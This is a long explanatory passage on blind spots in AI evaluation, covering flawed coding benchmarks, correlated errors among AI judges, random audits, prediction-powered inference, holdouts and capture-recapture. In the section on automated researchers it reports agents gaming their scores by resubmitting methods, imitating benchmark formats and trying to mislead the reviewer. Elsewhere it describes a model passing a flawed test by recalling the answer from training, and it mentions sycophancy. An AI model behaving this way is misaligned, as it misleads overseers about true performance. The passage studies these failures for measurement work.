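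Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the number of patches in the sample that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the share that maintainers would merge barely changed. Many of the patches that now passed were still too poorly written to merge. The next Claude model in the sample mostly improved code quality, which the tests don't measure, so the merge rate partly caught up with the pass rate. METR found only weak evidence that the gap between the two rates is widening over time, and that evidence mostly disappears when the comparison is limited to the best model at each date.

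The models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after a reviewer comments on it. On the other hand, maintainers were told to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models can't produce mergeable work.

This blind spot is in the metric, not the record, under the definition used here. The metric marks both a clean fix and a messy one as "passed", but anyone with time to read the patches can still tell them apart.

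### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also fail good patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

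The 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, and the full share could be higher because the audit didn't cover 362 of the benchmark's tasks. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to improve by writing better code.

A model could still improve its score by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. On a flawed task, a model that saw the original fix in training can pass while a model that writes an equally good fix from scratch fails. OpenAI stopped reporting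 scores on the benchmark.

The research organization Epoch AI had estimated that only 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed, partly because maintainers had merged a fix for every issue. A merged fix shows that an issue has a solution, but not that the tests accept other solutions. METR also had maintainers read 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found wrongly rejected work on just one issue. With a sample that small, the true share of such issues could be as high as about 19%. That share also differs from the share of flawed tasks, because a patch that fails a flawed test may be a bad patch anyway.

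Tests can fail good patches and pass bad ones, and these errors can cancel out in the total. Suppose 60 of 100 patches are good, and the tests pass 45 of the good ones and 15 of the bad ones. The score is 60%, which is correct, but 30 of the 100 grades are wrong. That may be tolerable for ranking models, but it is worse for reinforcement learning, which rewards each answer according to its own grade.

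OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Engineers judged 249 of those tasks broken, which leaves 482, but the best model passed 587. It must therefore have passed at least 105 tasks that the engineers judged broken. For 69 tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that weak tests let incomplete fixes through, so passing those is unsurprising, but the rest of the 105 are harder to explain. The model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, or the engineers may have been too strict.

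### From code to software people use

Even when a patch is good enough to merge, more work remains before anyone uses the product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted AI tools. They matched each one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

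| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A company would report a 180% gain from its AI tools if it counted commits, but 30% if it counted releases. Similarly, the number of new iPhone apps per month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the app stores studied.

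Demirer and colleagues don't blame anyone for gaming a metric. Their explanation is that AI speeds up writing code, while people still have to review it, combine it and decide what to release. In the production model they fit to the autocomplete data, if one stage receives A times as much input and people work no harder, its output is multiplied by

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete raised lines of code to 3.3 times their old level. For that increase, the model predicts 1.55 times as many files, and the measured figure was 1.51. However much lines of code increase, the model never predicts more than 1.59 times as many files. The researchers call the model highly stylized, and agents that also help with the later stages do better than it predicts.

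The study is observational and covers little of the software that companies write for internal use. It measures quality only through ratings and downloads. The additional apps may get little use because they are poor or because people haven't found them yet, and the data can't show which. Still, the study gives a reason not to measure an AI tool at the stage where the tool does the work, since the gain is largest there.

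### Two reviews of quality failures at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two accounts of declines in quality that its evaluations missed.

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three server faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September of that year. One sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions, and could make the model drop the most likely next word.

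The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. If, hypothetically, misrouting made a request 20 percentage points more likely to fail, the average success rate would fall by 0.16 points, too little to notice. At the worst hour, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same wrong server.

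Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the increase hard to distinguish from the usual number of complaints. Its evaluations didn't capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The company has since promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the servers customers use.

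Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three changes to the product around the model. One was an instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, and long answers cost more to produce. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline in quality, so the company released the instruction with the model on April 16. After users complained about quality, Anthropic ran broader evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It removed the instruction on April 20.

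A small drop is easy to miss even with a suitable test. If a model succeeds on 80% of tasks and its next version on 77%, a team that tests each version on a separate random sample needs about 2,800 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces that number. Anthropic doesn't give the size of its evaluations, so the original set may have been too small, or it may have lacked the kind of task on which the model got worse.

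Not all of these failures come from optimizing a metric.

| Change | What happened | Did pursuing a measured goal cause the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Three server faults, August 2025 | Ordinary bugs | No |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions, March 26, 2026 | A bug cleared it on every turn instead of once, so Claude became forgetful | No; the aim was speed, but the bug did the damage |
| Less reasoning by default, March 4, 2026 | Faster answers of slightly lower quality | Yes, but the tests had shown the loss |
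| Word limits, April 16, 2026 | Shorter answers and worse code | Yes, and the tests had missed it |

In the first two rows, the evaluations had blind spots, but nobody selected a change because of them. The reduced reasoning was a misjudged trade-off. Anthropic knew that quality would fall a little, expected users to value the speed more, and reversed the decision when users said they didn't. Only the word limits resemble the effort example, in which improving the measured part of a service makes an unmeasured part worse. Even there, people wrote the instruction by hand, whereas Cursor's Composer learned to make broken tool calls through training.

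Users noticed all of these problems in some form, which supports the case for user feedback, but they did so because they were reading the answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a Reddit user who points out that in an automated pipeline, a drop in quality can stay hidden until several tasks later.

### Why an AI judge passes the mistakes it shares

Developers usually can't run a test to check an essay or an answer to a customer's question, so they often have an AI judge grade it. A judge can catch a mistake only if it has some way to recognize it, so if the judge and the model both learned from the same wrong source, the judge will accept the model's wrong answer.

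Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random picks.

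Even unrelated models would tend to share more wrong answers than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and a mistake in the answer key would make two correct models look wrong together. Still, the overlap was larger between models from the same company or with the same design. More accurate models made fewer errors, but their errors overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies.

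The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Suppose this model, the judge, answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a candidate it grades answers 60 correctly.

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate right | 55 | 5 |
| Candidate wrong | 25 | 15 |

The judge marks the candidate correct whenever their answers match. They match on the 55 questions that both got right and on some of the 15 that both got wrong. If they chose the same wrong option on a third of those 15 (5 questions), the judge would report a score of 60%, which happens to be the candidate's true accuracy. If they chose the same wrong option on 60% of the 15 (9 questions), it would report 64%.

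Suppose the team finds a change that corrects five of the nine errors the candidate shares with the judge. The true score rises from 60% to 65%, but the reported score falls from 64% to 59% because the candidate no longer matches the judge on those questions. The team would discard the improvement. This is worse than ordinary inheritance, in which changes in the blind spot don't affect the score.

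Kim and colleagues found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. So a judge of this kind performs worst when a team is trying to build a model better than the judge. Many real judges work differently. Some read the reasoning along with the answer, and a good explanation might change their verdict. Others compare the answer with a reference answer.

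### Judges that are related to what they grade

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good work by others. Developers often try to avoid it by using a different model as the judge. According to Kim and colleagues, this may not be enough if the two models are related, because some judges greatly inflated the scores of other models from the same company. They also cite *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which found that judges favor models similar to themselves and that the mistakes of more capable models are more alike.

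The remedy for a judge's bias toward related models depends on the cause. If the judge scores a familiar style higher, a team can rewrite all the answers in one style before grading them. Rewriting won't help if the judge and the model make the same factual error.

A judge of a different type may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with "decision models", which grade work against a written rubric more cheaply and quickly. The two types agreed with each other more than with human labels, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. In this case the judges rated work lower than human raters did. The judges may all have applied the rubric too literally, or the raters may have followed unwritten conventions. The researchers can't distinguish these explanations, and some of the disagreement with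 human labels may come from disagreement among the raters.

Teams also try to reduce errors by having several judges vote. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. That sounds small. But the standard formula for the number of independent measurements that n correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

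where ρ is the average correlation. With n = 10 and ρ = 0.21, the result is about 3.5, the figure the researchers report. A hundred such judges would be worth 4.6, and no number of them would be worth more than 4.8.

Shared errors among AI judges affect decisions about which version to release. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis treated the judges' errors as independent. The best way to combine votes also depends on whether most of the judges share an error or only a few do. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking this with a small set of examples that have trusted answers.

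### A judge that shares 120 of 200 errors

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. An AI judge flags 80 of the wrong answers and no correct ones. It misses the other 120 because it makes the same mistakes as the assistant. The team then fixes every answer the judge flagged.

| | Before | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 800 | 880 |
| Wrong answers the judge flags | 80 | 0 |
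| Wrong answers the judge passes | 120 | 120 |
| Score reported by the judge | 92% | 100% |
| True share correct | 80% | 88% |

The work was worth doing, since 80 more answers are now right. But almost one answer in eight is still wrong, and the judge's perfect score gives the team no reason to continue.

Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it also catches 40% of the 200 wrong answers. If its misses are independent of the first judge's, it catches 48 of the 120 that the first judge missed, and the team can reach 92.8%. If it is a closely related model that misses 90% of those 120, it catches 12, and the team can reach only 89.2%.

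A judge that rejects correct answers can introduce new errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the judge accepts 120 of them because it makes the same errors. It rejects the other 80, along with 40 correct answers that it wrongly evaluates as false, so it reports that 88% are correct. If the team fixes the 80 real errors and changes the 40 correct answers until the judge accepts them, those 40 become wrong. The judge then reports 100%, but only 84% of the answers are correct.

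People might notice that they were being asked to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Reinforcement learning has no such safeguard, and it can also teach a model to produce more of the wrong answers that the judge passes, as in the experiments on optimizing against a reward model.

### When judges agree with people

The audit of SWE-bench Pro is a fairly encouraging case. An automated filter marked 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one by running the tests, reading the project's files and examining how models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task. The process using agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. "Not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task. In 74% of cases, the engineers' view of what was wrong overlapped with the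 agents'.

The agents had an advantage over many judges because they could run the code instead of relying on what they already believed. Anthropic reports something similar about the bug that made Claude forgetful. Human and AI reviewers had approved the faulty code, but when the company later gave Opus 4.7 all the relevant code, it found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. This was one bug in a change already known to be faulty, so it doesn't show how often such a reviewer would raise false alarms.

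The agents did worst at identifying tests that were too weak. They gave this as the main fault for 4.1% of the benchmark, compared with 9.4% for the engineers. Weak tests may be harder to spot than overly strict ones because attempts pass them, leaving fewer failures to investigate. The 74% is also not entirely independent evidence, since the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own view. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the audit has a selective-labels problem of its own.

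People's disagreements limit how well any judge can match them. Maintainers in the METR study approved only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged. An AI judge that disagreed with one maintainer about a third of the time might be no worse than another maintainer. Agreement with people is also weak evidence that a judge is accurate if those people share a mistake. Raters in the sycophancy experiments liked being told they were right, so a judge that matched their ratings perfectly would also favor answers that agreed with the rater.

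### Automated researchers and the checks they couldn't see

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which AI agents did the whole job of improving a model against a metric. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy and making unsupported claims, out of small open models. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read earlier results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score.

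For each problem, the agents optimized three to five public benchmarks at once. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.5 to 0.8 would get a share of 0.6. The agents' target was the geometric mean of these shares, which drops sharply if any one share is low. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an arithmetic mean of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, and a single share of zero makes the score zero.

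The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions. Each problem also had a hidden benchmark, which the agents' instructions mentioned but didn't name. Its data was stored under a separate user account, and the operating system blocked the agents from reading it. The researchers also ran Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and tries to provoke the bad behavior over several turns. They used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they treat Petri, which played no part in any choice, as the real test.

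For all ten problems, the top-scoring method outperformed the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Under Petri, the chosen methods did better in almost every comparison. This is good evidence that the agents changed the models' behavior and not only their scores.

The variety of benchmarks seems to have been essential. When one team of agents optimized a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), it achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two related benchmarks it had never been scored on. The researchers repeated this with three teams working on jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks it hadn't optimized was close to zero, so anyone who looked only at the optimized scores would have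 considered these runs successful.

All ten chosen models also got worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, even though the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. These drops passed the check because, with only 200 test prompts, it couldn't detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues write that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that abilities are unchanged. They also acknowledge that the methods may harm abilities the study didn't measure.

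Cheating was found in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve their plans. None of these attempts became a reported result. But Claude Opus 4.8 served as the agent, reviewed the code and confirmed suspected cheating, so the 2.4% could leave out tricks that this model tends not to recognize. Petri's auditor and judge was another Claude model, Sonnet 4.6.

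In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. Claude Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri score, so this result isn't an independent check, unlike the small models' Petri results.

The researchers chose all ten problems because they already had benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about research that has no benchmarks and whose results people find hard to judge. It argues that automating such research could produce systematic errors that both humans and AI agents miss, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone, and that developers could then be confident in an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to this kind of research. For new or rare kinds of failure, they suggest training a model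 to predict which ones a future system is likely to have, so that people can build a benchmark before the agents start.

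## How to find a blind spot and correct for it

A team can look for failures its current log would miss by writing down the ways a customer can end up without a solution and, beside each one, what the log would show. No such list can cover every failure a future system might have.

| What goes wrong | Entry in the chat log | Why the log misses it | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer asks for a human | Handover | It doesn't | The dashboard |
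| Customer gives up and closes the window | Resolved | It doesn't record the outcome | Random audit |
| Customer can't find the chat and phones instead | None | The whole case is missing | Sampling customers outside the log, or admitting some cases at random |
| Promised refund never arrives | Resolved after 24 hours | The outcome comes too late | Later follow-up, or a long-running comparison group |
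| Assistant and AI judge both use an old refund policy | Resolved, with a good grade | The grader makes the same mistake | A check that uses another source of information |

Each of the last four rows illustrates one of the four kinds of gap, and each needs a different kind of new evidence.

Staff can test for a suspected blind spot by acting it out. For example, ten employees could pose as customers, get a wrong answer and leave politely. If the dashboard counts all ten conversations as resolved, the blind spot is real. The test doesn't show how often real customers leave politely after a wrong answer.

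A list like this contains only failures that somebody thought of, and reading conversations without a fixed checklist can add others. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) describes how Nurture Boss, which makes an AI assistant for the apartment industry, put a space for open-ended notes beside each conversation. After reading dozens of conversations, the team found that the assistant failed 66% of the time when people used phrases like "two weeks from now". The team wrote tests for such dates, and the success rate rose from 33% to 95%. Husain has also seen teams celebrate a 10% rise in a "helpfulness score" while users still struggled with basic tasks. He is a consultant describing his own clients, and he gives no sample sizes. Reading transcripts can also miss some failures, because a reader can spot a wrong date but not a plausible answer that fails when the customer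 tries it.

### A random audit of 400 conversations

To measure how common silent failures are, the support team draws 400 of the month's 10,000 conversations at random, regardless of how the dashboard classed them. It then finds out whether each customer's problem was solved. Reading only the transcript would give an auditor no more information than the log, so she phones the customer a week later or checks whether the refund arrived.

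Suppose 120 of the 400 problems, or 30%, remain unsolved. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400) = 4.5 percentage points

so the true failure rate is probably between 25.5% and 34.5%. The dashboard's 12% is far outside that range. Even 50 conversations would have exposed the problem, since 15 failures out of 50 give a margin of about 13 points. Facebook's prevalence measure is an audit of this kind, applied to views of posts.

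The team already knows that every handover is a failure of the assistant, so it can use all 400 checks on the 8,800 conversations marked as resolved. It would find about 82 unsolved problems, and the margin of error for the overall failure rate would shrink to 3.5 points.

Confirming a small improvement is much harder than exposing a large error. Suppose a new version lowers the failure rate from 30% to 27%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the team has to audit

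(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.27 × 0.73) / 0.03² ≈ 3,550

conversations for each version. At ten minutes each, the 7,100 checks would take almost 1,200 hours. A fall to 20% would need only about 290 per version. So a team can afford an audit that shows whether its metric is badly wrong, but it probably can't audit its way through a series of small weekly changes.

Random audits also tend to miss rare harms. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 400 users would have about a one in four chance of including even one of them. A team has to search for such cases deliberately, and it can use the results to estimate how common they are only if it knows how likely the search was to pick each case.

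Customers who don't answer the phone can distort the estimate more than a small sample does. If the auditors reach 240 of the 400 customers and 72 of those still have the problem, the rate among those reached is 30%. But the rate among all 400 could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the other 160 still have the problem, to 58%, if all of them do. It is usually better to keep trying to reach 200 customers until nearly all have answered than to phone 2,000 once.

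### Adding cheap predictions to the audit

A team with an AI judge can have it read all 10,000 conversations at little cost. The judge's verdicts may be biased, but the audit shows by how much. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two as follows:

estimate = average prediction in the unaudited cases + average of (outcome − prediction) in the audited cases

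Suppose the judge flags 60% of the unsolved conversations and 5% of the solved ones, which gives an estimated failure rate of 21.5%. Among the 400 audited conversations, it flags 86, but 120 are unsolved, so its estimate is 8.5 percentage points too low. Adding 8.5 points to 21.5% gives a corrected failure rate of 30%.

The result is also more precise than the audit alone, because the audit now has to estimate only the judge's errors, which vary less than the outcomes do. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

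1.96 × √(variance of errors / n + variance of predictions / N)

where n is the number of audited cases and N the number of unaudited ones. In the example the margin falls from 4.5 to 3.9 points. If the predictions are bad enough, this formula can give a wider interval than the audit alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids that by giving the predictions a weight that depends on how informative they are. The margin in the example then falls to 3.6 points.

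*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that when unaudited data are plentiful, this method reduces the number of audits needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between predictions and outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome, R² follows from the failure rate and the judge's two error rates. Here it is about 0.38, so the team would need roughly 2,200 audits per version instead of 3,550 to confirm the fall from 30% to 27%.

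Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the judge is no better at the task than the system it grades, no unbiased method of this kind can cut the number of audits by more than half. In their experiments on two public benchmarks, larger savings appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

A team still needs the audit even if its judge usually agrees with people. Husain reports that one client's judge reached more than 90% agreement with the company's expert after three rounds of revision. But Dorner and colleagues show that 90% agreement allows a bias of up to 10 points in either direction. If the true success rate is 70%, such a judge could report anything from 60% to 80%. The bias can also differ between versions of the system, so the judge could rank them in the wrong order.

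Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the correction on six machine translation datasets in which people had scored every output, so they could compare each estimate with the full human average. When they relied only on GEMBA, an AI judge, intervals that should have contained the true difference between two systems 95% of the time contained it only about 30% of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those based on human scores alone. For very small samples, where the standard test could report too many false differences, they propose a permutation test, which makes different assumptions.

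They also found that comparisons are more precise when both systems get the same inputs. When people scored the two systems on different inputs, the variance of the estimated difference was 16% to 181% higher on average, depending on the dataset. A support company can't have a customer repeat the same conversation with both versions, but it can test both versions offline on the same requests.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes another approach, which estimates the judge's error rates on a small labelled set and uses them to correct its verdicts on the rest. In the support example, the corrected failure rate is (21.5% − 5%) / (60% − 5%) = 30%. This works only as long as the error rates hold. If a new version still fails 30% of the time but its mistakes sound more convincing, the judge might catch only 40% of them, down from 60%. It would then flag 15.5% of conversations, and the old correction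 would give a failure rate of 19%, an apparent 11-point improvement even though the true rate hasn't changed. Prediction-powered inference has the same problem when its correction comes from an old audit, so each new version needs some audits of its own.

Prediction-powered inference also assumes that the audited and unaudited cases come from the same population and that the judge didn't learn from the audited ones. It treats the auditors' verdicts as the truth, so if the auditors make the same mistakes as the judge, the correction leaves those mistakes in place.

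### Letting in cases that would be missing

A random audit of the chat log can't find customers who never opened the chat. The support company can look for them by drawing names from its full customer list and asking those customers whether they had a problem last month and what they did about it.

When a decision prevents an outcome from occurring, someone has to change the decision in some cases to observe the outcome. The lender approved 500 of 1,000 similar-looking applicants and saw 90 defaults. The other 500 would have produced 210. If the lender approves 50 of those 500 by lottery, it should see about 21 defaults. Each of the 50 represents ten applicants, so the lender would estimate 210 defaults among the 500 and 300 in total. The estimated default rate is 30%, with a margin of about 6.5 points, whereas reweighting the approved loans gave 18%. The loan officers never recorded who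 had a secure job, but this doesn't bias the new estimate because the lottery chose applicants at random.

*Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (2021) tests a limited form of such exploration on income and credit score data. The method corrected biased estimates for both groups in the data, but only in the long run. For one subgroup with 1,080 cases, the estimate moved in the right direction at first but was still wrong when the data ran out.

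Exploration can also hurt people. The lender's 21 defaults cost it money and leave 21 borrowers with debts they can't pay. A court can't randomly release people accused of murder to see what they do. Where a mistake would be serious, a team can often randomize an extra check instead of the decision. A hospital can give the definitive test to a random share of the patients whom the quick test cleared, which would also supply the data needed for Begg and Greenes's correction. If a team does have to randomize the decision, it can restrict this to cases near the cutoff, where the decision-makers are unsure. That limits the harm but provides little information about cases far from the cutoff.

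### Waiting for late outcomes

A holdout group is a randomly chosen set of users who keep the old version of a product while everyone else gets the new one. If the company keeps the group in place for months, it can see effects that a two-week A/B test would miss.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It describes a holdout at Facebook in which a random group of users saw posts ranked with fewer quality checks, such as those against clickbait. After one month, these users were more active by most measures, and about 0.4% more posts appeared on their screens. After two years, they were less active than other users. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above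 that of the holdout group.

Most participants thought that such reversals were rare and that the public literature exaggerates them because they make better stories. This is somewhat reassuring for teams that run short tests. However, Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic evidence is scarce, because long experiments are expensive and teams tend to stop those with very large effects early. The long-run outcome in most of their examples is also activity or revenue, so two weeks of activity may predict a year of activity very well without showing that anyone is better off.

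The size of an effect changes more often than its direction. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it approaches that size exponentially, a one-week test captures about 15% of the final effect.

A holdout has costs and limits of its own. Its members miss real improvements. If the company keeps changing the product, the comparison shows the combined effect of all the changes, so the team can't tell which one did the harm. And small effects on rare events need very large groups, as the support example shows. Suppose customers cancel their subscriptions within six months at these rates:

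| What happened in the chat | Before Change B | After Change B | Cancel within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solved | 7,000 | 7,000 | 5% |
| Handed over to a human | 1,200 | 600 | 20% |
| Left without a word, unsolved | 1,800 | 2,400 | 30% |
| Cancellations | 1,130 | 1,190 | |

Change B, which hid the "talk to a person" button, raises the cancellation rate from 11.3% to 11.9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, the company would need about 45,000 customers in each group. At 10,000 conversations a month, just enrolling them would take nine months.

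A surrogate index is a way to estimate the later outcome without waiting for it. The team fits a model to older data that includes both the early signals and the later outcome, then uses the model to predict the outcome from the early signals in a new test. The accuracy of the prediction depends on strong assumptions. The change must affect the outcome only through the early signals, nothing unrecorded may influence both the signals and the outcome, and the relationship in the older data must hold for the new change.

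Change B breaks these assumptions. In the old data, 20% of customers who were handed over later cancelled, compared with 10.1% of the rest. An index based on handovers therefore predicts that B will reduce cancellations from 1,130 to about 1,071, but they rise to 1,190. Statisticians call this kind of wrong sign the surrogate paradox. One workshop participant described one way a team can cause it on purpose. If activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, the team can send a notification every seven days, which raises the predictor and breaks its link with the outcome.

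*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with results measured at 63 days. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but the index identified only 65% to 79% of the tests that deserved a launch on the 63-day results. Both figures can be true if most tests show no clear effect, because agreement is easy on those tests. For example, if 10 of 100 tests deserve a launch and the index misses three of them, it can still be right about the other 97.

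These surrogates were simple and used early measurements of the long-term outcome itself. Workshop participants said that elaborate indices are often no better and that managers don't trust a number nobody can explain. They also preferred to learn how a surrogate relates to the long-term outcome from past experiments rather than from ordinary usage data. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, a range of methods based on ordinary usage data gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. A company can't know whether its own index gives biased estimates without running at least a few long experiments.

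### Testing the people and programs that check

To estimate how many errors a batch of answers contains, a team needs to know what share of them its reviewers catch. The team can estimate that share by adding answers with known errors to the batch. Suppose the reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors and also find 60 real ones. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the reviewers found about 40% of those too, so the batch contains about 150 real errors.

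The weak point of testing with planted errors is that people tend to plant errors they can imagine, which are often easier to catch than real ones. Errors taken from past complaints are more realistic, but they leave out silent failures, which no one reports. Planting good work is useful too. For example, METR's study included human patches that had already been merged, which showed how often maintainers reject acceptable work.

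Capture–recapture estimates the number of missed faults without planting any. Biologists use it to count animals by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and seeing how many tagged animals turn up in a second catch. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates its first use in software inspection to 1992.

Suppose one check finds 60 faults and a separate one finds 50, with 15 in common. The second check found 15 of the 60 faults known from the first, or a quarter. If it finds a quarter of all faults, its 50 finds imply a total of

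60 × 50 / 15 = 200

The two checks together found 95 different faults, so about 105 remain. Because only 15 faults turned up in both checks, chance alone makes the total uncertain by roughly 73 in either direction.

The calculation assumes that the checks are independent and that every fault is equally likely to be found, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains. In practice, some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 200 faults, half easy to find and half hard. The first check finds 50 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones, and the second finds 40 and 10. Even if the checks are independent within each half, both will find about 21 of the same faults (20 easy and one hard), and the formula gives a total of 143 instead of 200. The estimate is also too low if one reviewer tells the other what to look for, and too high if they divide up the work, since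 they then find few faults in common.

The worst case is a fault that neither check can detect. If the batch contained another 100 such faults, the counts would still be 60, 50 and 15, and the estimate would still be 200. Two AI judges that learned the same outdated refund policy would miss every answer based on it, and capture–recapture would not reveal the problem.

Studies of software inspection confirm that these estimates are usually too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam write in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that the method underestimates the remaining faults because real inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. They propose a correction based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough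 and the underestimation was substantial. A two-check estimate is therefore best read as a rough minimum. An estimate of 105 remaining faults gives the team good reason to keep looking, but faults may remain even when the estimate is zero, so a zero isn't a reason to stop.

The same problem affects random audits. If auditors overlook one in ten unsolved problems, the audit of 400 conversations will report 27% instead of 30%, and that 3-point error is as large as the improvement the team hoped to confirm. Having two auditors check some of the same cases helps. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops estimates for when inspectors miss defects and nobody has recorded which defects they found in common, and notes that having this record should make the estimates more precise. Auditors' standards also change as they see more examples, which Husain calls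 "criteria drift". A team that compares this year's audit with last year's should have the auditors grade some of last year's cases again.

### Guardrails and objections that can stop a release

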